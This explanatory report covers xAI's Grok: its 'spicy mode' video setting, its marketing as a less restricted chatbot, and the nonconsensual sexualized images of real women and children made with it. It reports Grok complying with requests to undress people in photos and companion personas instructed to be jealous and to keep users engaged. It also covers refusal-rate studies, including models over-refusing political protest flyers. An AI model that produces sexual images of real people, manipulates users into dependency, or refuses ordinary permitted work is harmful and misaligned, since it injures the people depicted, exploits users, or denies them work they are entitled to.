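# Grok Imagine's "spicy mode" and xAI's marketing of Grok as the less restricted chatbot

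## Grok, X and the points at which an image generator can be restricted

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It answers questions in text, and since the summer of 2025 it has also included Grok Imagine, which generates images and short videos. Grok Imagine's "spicy mode" setting turns an image into a sexually suggestive or partly nude video. When spicy mode appeared, xAI had been marketing Grok for almost two years as the chatbot that answers questions its rivals refuse.

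In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had Grok produce sexualized images of real women and children. News organizations put the count in the millions, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation that began on January 15. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, described a trend of users asking Grok on X to alter existing photographs, whereas spicy mode makes videos. Whether spicy mode led to the images depends on which part of the product made them and where xAI could have stopped them.

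### Who owns Grok and X

Musk bought Twitter in 2022 for $44 billion, including debt, and later renamed it X. He started xAI as a separate company in 2023, partly because he disliked OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he had helped found (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*). In November 2023, the first version of Grok became available to paying subscribers inside X. A separate app and website followed a little over a year later.

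On March 28, 2025, xAI bought X with shares in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Musk said the purpose was to "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent" of the two companies (Turner, 2025, *Musk says his xAI startup bought X at $33 billion valuation*). On February 2, 2026, a few weeks after the wave of sexualized images, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, including Grok and X. The business was renamed SpaceXAI in July. In October, Musk announced another new name, SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The full name is now SpaceX Super Intelligence, but the regulators and reporters who dealt with the images in early 2026 knew the company as xAI.

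X Corp. operated the social network and X.AI LLC developed the chatbot. They were separate legal entities under common ownership, and the Canadian regulator opened a complaint against each.

Grok and X are commercially linked, though. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its public share sale in June 2026, describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for the company's AI products and lists Grok's "deep integration with X" as an advantage over competitors. X supplies Grok with roughly 350 million posts a day. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst whom Turner quotes, pointed out that xAI can also cut other companies off from that data.

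For the images, the more important consequence is that xAI could control both what Grok generated and what stayed on X. If the two had separate owners, Grok's owner could refuse to make a picture but could not delete it from X, and X's owner could not control how pictures were made. xAI also had an incentive to encourage use of both products, because SpaceX reports the monthly users of Grok and X as a combined figure and its definition of "daily posts" includes what Grok generates for users. That incentive applies to use in general and is not evidence that anyone at the company wanted abusive images.

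### Where Grok makes images and who sees them

People can make images with Grok in a private chat or in its own app and website, where Grok Imagine is one of the main functions. *X Turns Off Grok's Public AI Image Maker For Most Users*, APH Networks' repost of a PCMag article, notes that these images are not automatically public. They go to the person who asked, who can save them and post them anywhere.

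The automated Grok account on X, by contrast, answers requests in public posts. Any X user with access to it can tag it in a post and make a request. If the request is for a picture, the picture appears in the thread for every reader to see, without the user separately deciding to publish it. The request can be posted directly under someone else's photograph, so that the person in the photograph and their followers see the altered version next to the original.

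X has also built controls into its own pages, chiefly the edit image button of late December 2025. According to AlternativeTo's *X now lets any user AI-edit other users’ images without consent*, the user writes a request, previews the result, and can then share it to a profile page or into the feed that X recommends to others. The preview is private, and publishing the image takes a separate but very short step.

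xAI can set different limits in each of these places, even where the same model does the work. On January 9, 2026, for example, the Grok account began telling users that they needed a paid subscription to generate images, while the standalone app went on making them for free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A statement that "Grok" allows or blocks something therefore means little until one knows where.

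Researchers can collect and count the pictures that the Grok account posts publicly, but they cannot do the same for pictures made privately in the app, so the scale of abuse there is harder to know. A person whose photo somebody has altered in the app may never find out.

### Text to image, photo editing and video

To generate an image from text, a user supplies only words. The developer has trained the model on a very large number of pictures with descriptions, from which it learns statistical associations between words and how things look. If a user requests a lighthouse in fog, the model produces a lighthouse that need not exist, and a person in such an image need not be real either. The main exception is a request that names someone famous, because the training pictures may well have included enough photos of them for the model to produce a likeness.

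In image editing, the user supplies an existing picture and an instruction, and the model keeps most of the picture and redraws the rest. xAI added editing to Grok in March 2025. Its consumer FAQ says users can upload their photos and ask Grok to edit them, and its app-store listing lists removing objects and changing backgrounds as examples.

When a user asks an image generator to edit a photo of a person, the photo supplies the face, so the model doesn't need to know who the person is. It can depict a schoolteacher with forty followers as easily as a film star. Blocking celebrities' names gives some protection when users generate an image from text, but none when they edit a photo, because the request need not contain a name. The user also needs no connection to the person shown. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) quotes an X user who worried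 that anyone could now alter a family photo on the platform, however old.

An image-to-video generator takes one still picture and generates the frames that follow, often with sound. The control for this on X produced six-second clips with audio, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site. The still sets what the person looks like at the start, and the model generates everything the person does after that. Spicy mode is an option at this step.

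Users can also chain these operations, for instance by editing a photo and then animating the result. A limit on one operation does not restrict the others unless the company applies it to them too.

### What counts as an abusive image

A nonconsensual intimate image is a nude or sexual image of a real person, made or shared without their consent. It can be genuine, such as a private photo leaked by a former partner, or generated. Undressing, also called nudification, means altering a photo of a clothed person so that they appear nude or barely clothed. Child sexual abuse material is sexual imagery of a minor, regardless of consent. Whether a generated or merely suggestive image falls into this category depends on the applicable law.

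The limits of these definitions matter for Grok. Some laws define an intimate image by what it exposes, such as genitals or bare breasts, or by a sexual act. If someone alters a photo of a woman in office clothes to show her in a bikini, the result may fall outside such a law, even though she never posed that way or agreed to it. It is still undressing in the sense above, but a company that blocks only what a narrow nudity law forbids will allow it. Other laws may cover the picture. The Canadian case, for example, rests on PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, and concerned the use of people's personal information without valid consent.

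### Where a company can place a limit

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) that Grok's image tool launched "without proper safeguards". A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from producing or showing forbidden content. Safeguards can act at very different points, which are easier to tell apart with a harmless request. Suppose a man posts a photo of himself on a bicycle under a grey sky, and a friend replies, tagging the Grok account and asking it to make the sky blue.

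**Training data.** Before anyone uses a model, the developer chooses the pictures it learns from, and can leave out nude images or images of children. A model trained on few nude images tends to draw nude bodies badly, while its ability to draw unrelated things, such as a blue sky, is unaffected. But this filtering is blunt and hard to change after training. It is also incomplete, because a model can combine things it learned separately.

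The cyclist has some control at this stage. X explains on its help page that users can choose whether xAI trains on their public posts, and that making an account private also keeps its posts out of training. That choice affects only training and does not stop the friend from having Grok alter the photo. AlternativeTo noted that the edit image button had no opt-out when it appeared.

**Training the model to refuse.** Developers can further train a model on examples of requests it should decline, and they can add standing instructions to every conversation. Neither method guarantees the right response. The model may respond differently to the same request when it is reworded, and a model that refuses too readily will turn away swimwear designers and medical illustrators. The request for a blue sky resembles none of the examples the model was trained to decline, so the model complies.

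Age and payment checks restrict who can use the image generator. Common Sense Media found that Grok asked only for a self-reported birthdate, which a child can falsify, and that xAI did not enforce its own rule requiring a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17. xAI offers Grok free of charge and sells plans with higher limits. Requiring a subscription reduces the number of people who can make images and links each of them to a means of payment, which may deter some. It does not change what the images can show, and Common Sense Media objected that a company that charges for the function profits from the abuse.

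**Screening the request.** A separate program can check the words and any attached photo before the generator starts. This saves computing power because the generator never runs on a blocked request. It also allows a stricter rule for photos of real people. For example, the company could permit changes to the sky behind a cyclist but block changes to his clothes. A program that checks only the text can't apply this rule because it has no information about who or what is in the photo.

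**Screening the output.** Another program can check the finished picture before anyone sees it. In this example it would find a clothed adult, a bicycle and a blue sky, and let the picture pass. The check can catch nude images that result from innocent requests or from requests worded to hide what the user wants. Someone still has to decide what the program blocks, and if it blocks only nudity, the bikini edit will pass. Video takes more work to check because a clip that starts out harmless may not stay that way.

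**Written rules.** The friend accepted xAI's terms by using the service. Terms can clearly forbid sexual images of real people and still stop none of them, unless the company builds the prohibition into the checks above or suspends accounts that break it. They do give the company grounds to act against a user and to argue that the user is at fault. The Canadian commissioner did not accept that the companies could shift responsibility to users. According to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026), he held the companies responsible because they provide the service that collects the personal information and generates the deepfakes. The companies rejected his findings and said they had already removed illegal content and limited what users could do with Grok.

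**Removal after publication.** Once the Grok account has posted the picture of the cyclist with a blue sky, he can report the post through X's ordinary tools. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists these tools alongside a button for flagging bad output in the Grok app and on the website. In the app, however, usually only the person who asked for the image can press that button. X also removes a post only after people have seen the picture and perhaps copied it, which matters far more if the picture undresses him than if it changes the sky. A company can shorten the delay by searching for such images itself, and xAI has promised the Canadian commissioner to do so rather than wait for complaints, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

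## The 2023 launch of a chatbot that answers "spicy questions"

On November 4, 2023, xAI announced Grok and offered an early version to a limited number of users in the United States. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) describes a chatbot modeled on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's science fiction comedy, and "intended to answer almost anything". It promises "a bit of wit", "a rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", though xAI did not say what made a question spicy.

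Musk and his staff promoted Grok's personality more than its technology. Musk called it "based", internet slang for speaking your mind without caring who disapproves, and said it loved sarcasm. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, called it "a little spicy sometimes too", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Launches X’s AI Tool Grok, a ‘Rebellious’ Rival to ChatGPT*.

Musk also posted a screenshot of Grok's reply to a request for step-by-step instructions for making cocaine. OODA Loop's *Elon Musk debuts ‘Grok’ AI bot to rival ChatGPT, others* recounts that the reply opened with "Oh sure!" and a sarcastic offer to fetch the recipe. Thalen, a Daily Dot reporter, noted that it ended by telling the user it was joking. Musk was more serious in his comment on the reply, saying that the threshold for what Grok would tell people, "if pushed", was whatever a reasonable browser search would find,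 which he described as "a lot" (Salon's *Elon Musk begins testing on a snarky AI bot named Grok* (2023)). The reasoning is that a chatbot adds no danger by repeating public information, which is only partly true because a chatbot can also gather scattered material, explain it and answer follow-up questions.

xAI's announcement was more cautious than its founder. The company wanted to empower users "subject to the law", and it undertook to develop "reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use".

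Musk's reasons for wanting such a chatbot were largely political. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's new AI chatbot will answer the 'spicy' questions* recalls that in April 2023 Musk said he would build a rival called TruthGPT because the leading companies were making their chatbots too "politically correct". In an earlier reply to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he had equated training AI to be "woke" with training it to lie, and called the danger deadly. The Conversation reported that he saw political correctness in an AI as the risk itself, which implies that removing some restrictions makes AI safer.

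### Four meanings of "less restricted"

A chatbot can be less restricted than its rivals in its tone, its political opinions, the dangerous information it gives out, or the sexual content it produces. A company decides each of these separately, so a chatbot that swears constantly may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

The 2023 marketing most plainly promised a looser tone. Grok had a "regular" mode and a sarcastic "fun" mode, which was the default. The setting could also change the content of an answer. When the journalist Jules Roscoe tested both modes for Vice in December 2023, the answer in regular mode identified the Pizzagate conspiracy theory as false, while the answer in fun mode presented two sides. xAI went further in 2025 with a voice mode for Grok 3, the model it released that February, and TechRadar's headline read "Grok 3's voice mode is unhinged, and that's the point".

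On political opinion, the announcement said only that AI tools should be useful to "people of all backgrounds and political views". By attacking "woke" AI, Musk signaled to customers which views he thought other companies had neglected. On dangerous information, he promised a good deal in his remark about browser searches, though the announcement set limits based on the law and the risk of catastrophic misuse.

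The announcement did not mention sexual content. Early users posted chats in which Grok talked readily about sex, drugs and religion, which The Conversation said Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard would refuse to discuss. These text conversations fitted a broad reading of "spicy". Sexualized pictures of real people followed in August 2024, with Grok's first image generator. In 2025, xAI began to market sexual content as an attraction in its own right, most visibly with the AI companion Ani in July. A month later, it used "spicy" as the name of a Grok Imagine setting, where the meaning was plainly sexual.

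### The August 2024 image generator

Grok could not make pictures until xAI released Grok-2 in August 2024. X's paying subscribers could then generate them inside Grok using Flux, a text-to-image model from Black Forest Labs, a German startup that had launched that month. Musk called Grok "the most fun AI in the world!" Windows Central's *Elon Musk says 'Grok is the most fun AI in the world'* quotes users who called Grok-2 "uncensored" and praised Musk for defending the free speech of "humans and machines alike".

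One user quoted by Digital Trends said Grok was ten times more fun than ChatGPT because it would make pictures of real people and ChatGPT would not. GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* reported that OpenAI's image generator, Dall-E, had rules against pictures of politicians. X users wrote 166,000 posts about Grok on August 15, two days after xAI announced the image features, according to a count by the data firm PeakMetrics reported in The Edge Malaysia (2024).

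Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman tested Grok's limits. It produced images of Barack Obama in a coffin and Joe Biden kneeling before Donald Trump, but not of Kamala Harris in handcuffs. When she asked for Harris as a Nazi, she got Harris in a pantsuit and pearls. She asked several times for a nude image of Taylor Swift and got a modest, clothed picture each time (Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X’s chatbot*). The Guardian, however, reviewed Grok-generated images of Swift, Harris and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in lingerie, and reported that ChatGPT rejected such requests (The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*).

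The limit on nudity was also unreliable. Information Age's *Elon Musk’s AI generator, Grok, is lacking filters* reports that The Verge could not get a picture of a naked woman, but that other users apparently could. xAI had not published a detailed content policy for images. Grok would list its restrictions when asked, as Robertson found for The Verge, but the list was generated text and did not match what the tool produced. Information Age saw swastikas and nudity that X users attributed to Grok, although Grok had reportedly said it would not make hateful or pornographic images.

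As early as August 2024, xAI's limit for pictures of real women was, in practice, roughly nudity. A sexualized picture could pass if the woman was wearing something, whether or not she had agreed to it. The bikini pictures of late 2025 fall within the same limit. The 2024 tool generated pictures only from text, however, so it mainly put famous people at risk until xAI added photo editing.

Critics in 2024 were mostly worried about the upcoming election. Eddie Perez, a former Twitter director, asked NPR (2024) why anyone would release such a tool two and a half months before a major election. Alejandra Caraballo, a civil rights attorney at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, called it "reckless". The criticism did not lead to a markedly stricter product. The Verge's *X gives Grok a new photorealistic AI image generator* describes Grok's next image model, Aurora, as more photorealistic, with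 similarly few apparent restrictions, and says it would depict public figures.

### Grok's political answers

Grok at first disappointed people who had expected an "anti-woke" chatbot. After xAI opened it to subscribers in December 2023, users found that it gave progressive answers about social justice, climate change and transgender identity. David Rozado, who studies political bias in chatbots, gave Grok's regular mode political orientation tests. Its answers had a strong libertarian streak but leaned left on subjects from foreign policy to culture, according to AIPressRoom's *My Surprisingly Unbiased Week With Elon Musk’s ‘Politically Biased’ Chatbot*. Rozado called his results anecdotal. Musk objected that one of the tests had ridiculous questions and that Rozado's chart exaggerated the problem, but he promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral" (Business Insider).

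xAI later moved Grok's answers by rewriting its standing instructions, known as the system prompt. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions, and The Decoder summarizes the result: instructions such as "be politically incorrect" shifted the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. A version for businesses, without the same editorial adjustments, gave more neutral answers. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that new instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them.

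That month Grok also began publicly calling itself "MechaHitler". Musk said on July 9 that it had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts on X (PolitiFact). By that account, the company was able to start screening the Grok account's posts within days, almost six months before the wave of sexualized images.

Sometimes the instructions made Grok less open. In February 2025, it was briefly instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI for making the change without approval.

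Comparisons with other chatbots don't show Grok to be an extreme political outlier. In July 2025 the evaluation company Promptfoo compared Grok 4 with models from OpenAI and Google and with Anthropic's Claude. All four scored left of center, with Grok and Claude closest to neutral, though Grok took maximalist positions most often (Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*). Musk still markets Grok as different from its rivals. In a 2026 post about whether America is on stolen land, he called the newer Grok 4.20 "BASED" and its rivals "weak sauce" (quoted by Fox News).

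### How often Grok refuses

SpeechMap, a volunteer-run research project, measures chatbots' willingness to write what users want, which is separate from the chatbots' own opinions. It asks models to write about contentious subjects, and another AI model sorts the responses into complete answers, evasions and refusals. In April 2025, Grok 3 answered 96.2 percent of the requests, compared with an average of 71.3 percent for all models, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. In a later ranking of 19 companies by their recent models, SpeechMap put xAI first, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th.

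xAI worked to keep that position. When a model called grok-4-fast scored only 78 percent, someone from the company asked SpeechMap to test it again, after xAI had changed the system prompt to reduce refusals. The score rose to 94.1 percent in the version that reasons before answering and 97.9 percent in the version that does not. This is better evidence of intent than any slogan, since it shows xAI treating refusals of controversial requests as a fault to repair.

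In 2026, xAI lost its lead to the French company Mistral. Grok 4.20 scored 98.2 percent with reasoning but 62.6 percent without it. SpeechMap had also replaced its judge, an OpenAI model, with one from xAI, which looks like a conflict of interest. The share of complete answers across 569,000 responses barely changed, from 63.8 to 63.6 percent, though Anthropic's score fell by 3.6 points.

Tests with other requests find a much smaller gap. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair asking for help on one American political topic from opposing sides. Grok 4 refused almost none, two Claude models refused 3 and 5 percent, and Meta's Llama 4 refused 9 percent. Anthropic sells a competing product and used a Claude model as the grader, but bias toward Claude is unlikely to explain a result in which Grok refused less than Claude. The Future of Free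 Speech's *That Violates My Policies* tested models from eight companies with more than 500 prompts. Grok 4 got a perfect score for openness on contentious issues, but the study also found that outright refusals had become rare in general. SpeechMap probably finds bigger differences because its requests are more provocative.

Those figures don't cover dangerous information, where the evidence is mixed. Daily Dot reported complaints from AI experts that Grok had described how to make illegal drugs and had given other alarming answers, and that xAI was not responding to their messages. In August 2025, Forbes (2025) found instructions for making fentanyl and bombs among the hundreds of thousands of user chats that xAI had made searchable on the web. These individual cases don't show how often Grok gave such answers or how it compared with rivals. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025)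 compared four models, including Grok-2, on questions about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73 percent of them and Mistral's model attempted every one, so xAI was not the only company with a permissive model.

In a larger test in May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that kept the task the same and changed the target, from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen or a toxin. Refusal rates ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent. Despite Grok's marketing as the less restricted chatbot, Grok 4.20 ranked seventh for refusals overall and was the best at distinguishing levels of risk. Its refusal rate was about 79 percentage points higher for the riskiest targets than for the harmless ones.

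The researchers also wrote 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim and gave each one to every model five times. Grok refused all 75 attempts, while Mistral's model refused one. The two companies had competed for the top of SpeechMap's table, but their models responded in opposite ways on biological weapons risks, so a permissive policy on political speech evidently need not extend to everything else. Weidener and colleagues tested the models through programming interfaces with a neutral system prompt, so the results may not apply to Grok on X. The Grok model they tested was also much newer than the one Musk was promoting in 2023.

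### The argument for fewer refusals and the criticism at launch

xAI had a real complaint to work with. TechRadar observed in 2023 that ChatGPT's users were increasingly frustrated by its unwillingness to discuss taboo subjects. ChatGPT told Fortune that it would not answer questions about political bias, propaganda or conspiracy theories (Pringle (2023), in *Meet Grok*), although a chatbot's description of its own rules is weak evidence of how it behaves.

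Stronger evidence came in July 2026 from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. It asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. The models refused 14 percent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 percent about countries with restrictive ones, even though the researchers sent the requests from Australia and the models ran mostly on American servers. Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing that country's laws against insulting the monarchy (Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026)). These results support the complaint about rivals and give an Australian who wants a protest flyer good reason to prefer a chatbot that will write one. But the Board did not test Grok, so the results don't show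 that xAI solved the problem.

Critics at launch mostly accepted that rival chatbots were dull. In Fortune's *xAI’s ‘rebellious’ Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans*, David Meyer granted that they could be "annoyingly anodyne" but said there was a reason for it. Musk had founded xAI on the idea that a "maximally curious" and "truth-seeking" AI would take an interest in humanity and help it survive, and Meyer found it "awfully strange" that the company's first demonstration of safe AI was a sarcastic chatbot. The Conversation noted that Musk had attended an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England only days earlier. He had also signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced models, but now said he had done so "knowing it was futile".

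Meyer's objection is fair but limited. Sarcasm makes a model neither dangerous nor truthful, so Grok's personality had little to do with xAI's stated theory of safety. The objection also doesn't address the most persuasive defense of Grok, that adults can decide for themselves what to read. That defense works well for a rude joke or a one-sided essay, where the person who asks for the text is the one who reads it. It is much weaker for a picture of Taylor Swift in lingerie, because Swift had no part in the decision.

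## Sexual companions and the loosening of rules inside xAI in 2025

In July 2025, xAI added AI companions to Grok, chatbot characters with personas and avatars, made for ongoing personal conversation. The best known was Ani, an anime-style blonde woman with big blue eyes, a lace choker and a sleeveless black dress. Ani flirted with users and steered conversations toward sex, and Business Insider (2025) reported that the character could strip on command.

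The defense that adults can decide for themselves was weak for pictures of Taylor Swift, but it works much better for Ani, because Ani is a cartoon and an adult who flirts with it does nothing to anyone else. Ani matters to the later scandal mainly because of how xAI built it. To make Grok good at sexual conversation, the company had its staff work on material it had earlier advised them to skip, and very few people there worked on safety. This account rests on a handful of documents and on testimony from current and former employees, many of them anonymous.

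### How Ani kept users talking

Ani follows standing instructions that users do not normally see. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had exposed them, along with the instructions for doctor, therapist and conspiracy theorist personas. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, also quoted some of the site's source code, which the newspaper had obtained and verified.

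xAI had written that Ani should expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and shout expletives when jealous. Another line described Ani as always somewhat aroused and ready to be as explicit as Literotica, a website for erotic stories. Some of the instructions for other companions had nothing to do with sex. If a conversation stalled, one companion was to bring up a fun question or a random story. The conspiracy theorist was to ask follow-up questions to keep "the human engaged". Keeping people in the conversation seems to have been xAI's aim for the characters generally, with sex as one way of doing it.

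The app also rewarded people for coming back. Common Sense Media's January 2026 tests, reported in its review *Grok and @grok on X*, found a relationship level that rose as the user spent time with a companion and did things it "liked". Keeping up a "streak" of use unlocked new clothing for the character. Push notifications invited users back, sometimes into a sexual scene. Full access to the companions cost money. The testers also found that companions acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends, roughly as one would expect from Ani's instructions.

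Common Sense Media concluded that xAI designed the companions to create emotional dependency. The instructions and rewards show that xAI wanted long and frequent conversations, but it would take a study of users over time to show whether they became dependent.

Grok separated adult and teenage users poorly. People whose birthdate in the app made them under 18 could use only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi, but in long conversations it began to answer in the adult companions' voices and with explicit content. Grok's website did not ask users their age.

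### The Washington Post investigation

Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, along with several people familiar with Musk's thinking. Some spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. In *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, an article for The Independent, Dodds counts at least seven former employees among the sources. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment, and X did not respond to a separate one.

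In spring 2025, xAI asked members of its human data team to sign a waiver pledging to work with profane content, including sexual material. The team oversees hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's outputs so that the company can improve them. xAI warned in the waiver that the material might be traumatizing and cause psychological stress. The Post obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it.

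By itself, the waiver shows only that xAI expected its staff to handle sexual content some months before Ani appeared. The reason could have been innocent, since somebody has to look at disturbing material to teach a model to refuse it, and a responsible employer would warn them. Former employees explained what the company wanted the content for.

Three people told the Post that xAI had originally advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's work, to avoid teaching the chatbot to make it. Two said this had changed by summer 2025. One person who worked on the image generator recalled hearing that it was fine to label AI-generated nudes. Another, who worked on audio, said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence. The Post also describes a human resources note telling the team to ask job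 candidates whether they were comfortable with explicit material, but does not say whether its reporters saw a copy.

If the former employees are right, xAI removed a safeguard at the training stage for both images and conversation, and came to rely more on its checks of requests and finished images.

The person who worked on the image generator also said that requests to "undress" someone were common from spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. The percentage deserves little weight because it is one worker's impression from the requests they happened to see. The timing is more informative because it means at least one person inside the company was seeing these requests several months before spicy mode.

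Two of the Post's sources said Musk was constantly at xAI's offices after he left his government job in May 2025, and sometimes slept there. They said that in meeting after meeting he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking with Grok. A jealous companion that asks for attention and never lets a conversation lapse is an obvious way to raise that number. The published instructions therefore give some support to this part of the sources' account, although they do not mention the measure.

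Dodds summarizes the investigation as alleging that Musk's drive for popularity caused Grok's behavior. The timeline complicates this account slightly, because xAI sent out the waiver weeks before Musk left government and started coming to the office every day. He ran the company throughout, so he may well have approved the change remotely.

### Warnings from X's safety staff

Two people told the Post that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in messages, that the AI tools could let users make possibly illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Siddiqui and colleagues do not quote any of the messages. *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* (Gold, CNN, January 2026) cites a source with knowledge of X who said that staff also raised concerns about inappropriate content with Musk himself. New Mexico's attorney general makes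 a similar claim about ignored warnings in a December 2026 lawsuit, according to *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026).

Staff at X had reason to worry because X usually found child sexual abuse material by comparing uploaded pictures with a database of known illegal images. This works well for files that people keep sharing, but a picture that Grok has just altered matches nothing in the database, so it gets through unless another check catches it.

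Although X and xAI had merged by then, X's safety staff struggled to work out which xAI team to contact, two sources told the Post. Gold, citing people who worked on both products, reports that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly. In November 2025, X laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, according to a report by The Information cited by Gold.

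### What the people training Grok saw

Business Insider published its interviews with xAI workers on September 21, 2025, three months before the wave of sexualized images. The article is valuable evidence because the later scandal could not have influenced the workers' accounts.

Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged* reports that Business Insider spoke to more than 30 current and former workers. Twelve said they had encountered sexual material involving minors, either AI-generated files or users' requests for them. One former worker told Business Insider that it was sickening to see how many people were looking for such material, according to Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*. These accounts establish that users requested this material, but not how often Grok complied, since reviewers may also see requests that the model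 refused.

Some of the workers were on "Project Rabbit", which xAI set up to improve Grok's conversational abilities. They transcribed users' conversations with the chatbot, many of them explicit. One called the recordings "audio porn" and compared the work to eavesdropping, because the users did not realize that people might be listening. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* (2025) connects the project to the training of avatars including Ani. xAI paused the project in spring 2025, resumed it later and ended it in August.

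The Post's sources described something very similar. A manager on the human data team said staff suddenly had to deal with a stream of sexually charged audio, including lewd conversations between people in Teslas and the cars' chatbot. The two investigations may share sources, so they may not be fully independent confirmations.

Business Insider also asked about xAI's reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organization that collects companies' reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024. According to Tangermann, OpenAI and Anthropic have filed reports of AI-generated abuse material, but xAI filed none for 2024. In the first half of 2025, the total for all companies passed 440,000, up from fewer than 6,000 in the first half of 2024.

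The 440,000 reports came from the whole industry, so they are weak evidence about Grok. A company may file no reports because it had nothing to report or because it wasn't looking properly. Grok also could not make pictures until August 2024.

xAI's own figures rose steeply afterward. In an April 2026 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Fernández (2026), who heads xAI's government affairs in the Americas, wrote that the company had submitted more than 135,000 reports in 2025. It had already submitted another 127,000 in 2026, almost as many in 16 weeks as in the whole previous year. Better detection, more abuse or both could explain the increase. Fernández did not say how many of the reports concerned pictures that Grok had made, as opposed to files that users uploaded or requests that it turned down.

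xAI filed many early reports, but in late 2025 NCMEC told the company that they lacked details that would help the police pursue offenders. By January 10, 2026, xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more information. Grassley (2026) relayed NCMEC's view that the company had improved but could improve further.

### Why permitted sexual content makes illegal content harder to separate

Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider that a company that doesn't "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant" faces a more complex problem with more gray areas. Fallon McNulty of NCMEC said that a company whose model allows nudity must take very strong measures to ensure that the model produces nothing involving children.

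A company that forbids all sexual images only has to decide whether each picture is sexual. If it allows sexual images of adults, it must also decide whether the person shown is an adult. A generated figure has no birthdate, so the program can only estimate an age from appearance. If the estimate is too high, the company produces child sexual abuse material, and if it is too low, the company blocks an image it has told paying customers they can have. Under a complete ban, these mistakes would do no harm because the picture would never appear.

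The separation is difficult but possible. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can scan an image for a child and make the model behave more cautiously if it finds one. Adler said the drawbacks are slower responses, more computation and some refusals of harmless requests. Those refusals would have been especially unwelcome at xAI, which competed on refusing less than its rivals.

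Pfefferkorn's argument explains the risk to children better than it explains the pictures of women in bikinis. Even a strict ban on nudity would have allowed most of those pictures. xAI could have barred changes to real people's clothes and still sold adult content with invented characters. It could also have allowed sexual conversation with Ani while keeping all sexual material out of the image generator. The companions made a looser image policy easier to imagine, and may have given staff practice in handling explicit material, but they did not commit xAI to such a policy.

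### The size of the safety team and the people who left

Two of the Post's sources said that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. The South Korean newspaper Herald Business, citing a June 2026 article in The Information, reported that the team had about six people in late 2025 and has since shrunk.

Both figures could be right. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, and separately mention a small group of senior staff who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior. Counting both groups would give a total closer to six. The team may also have grown during the year. Even the higher number is very small for a company that offered the public a chatbot, companions, an image generator and a video generator.

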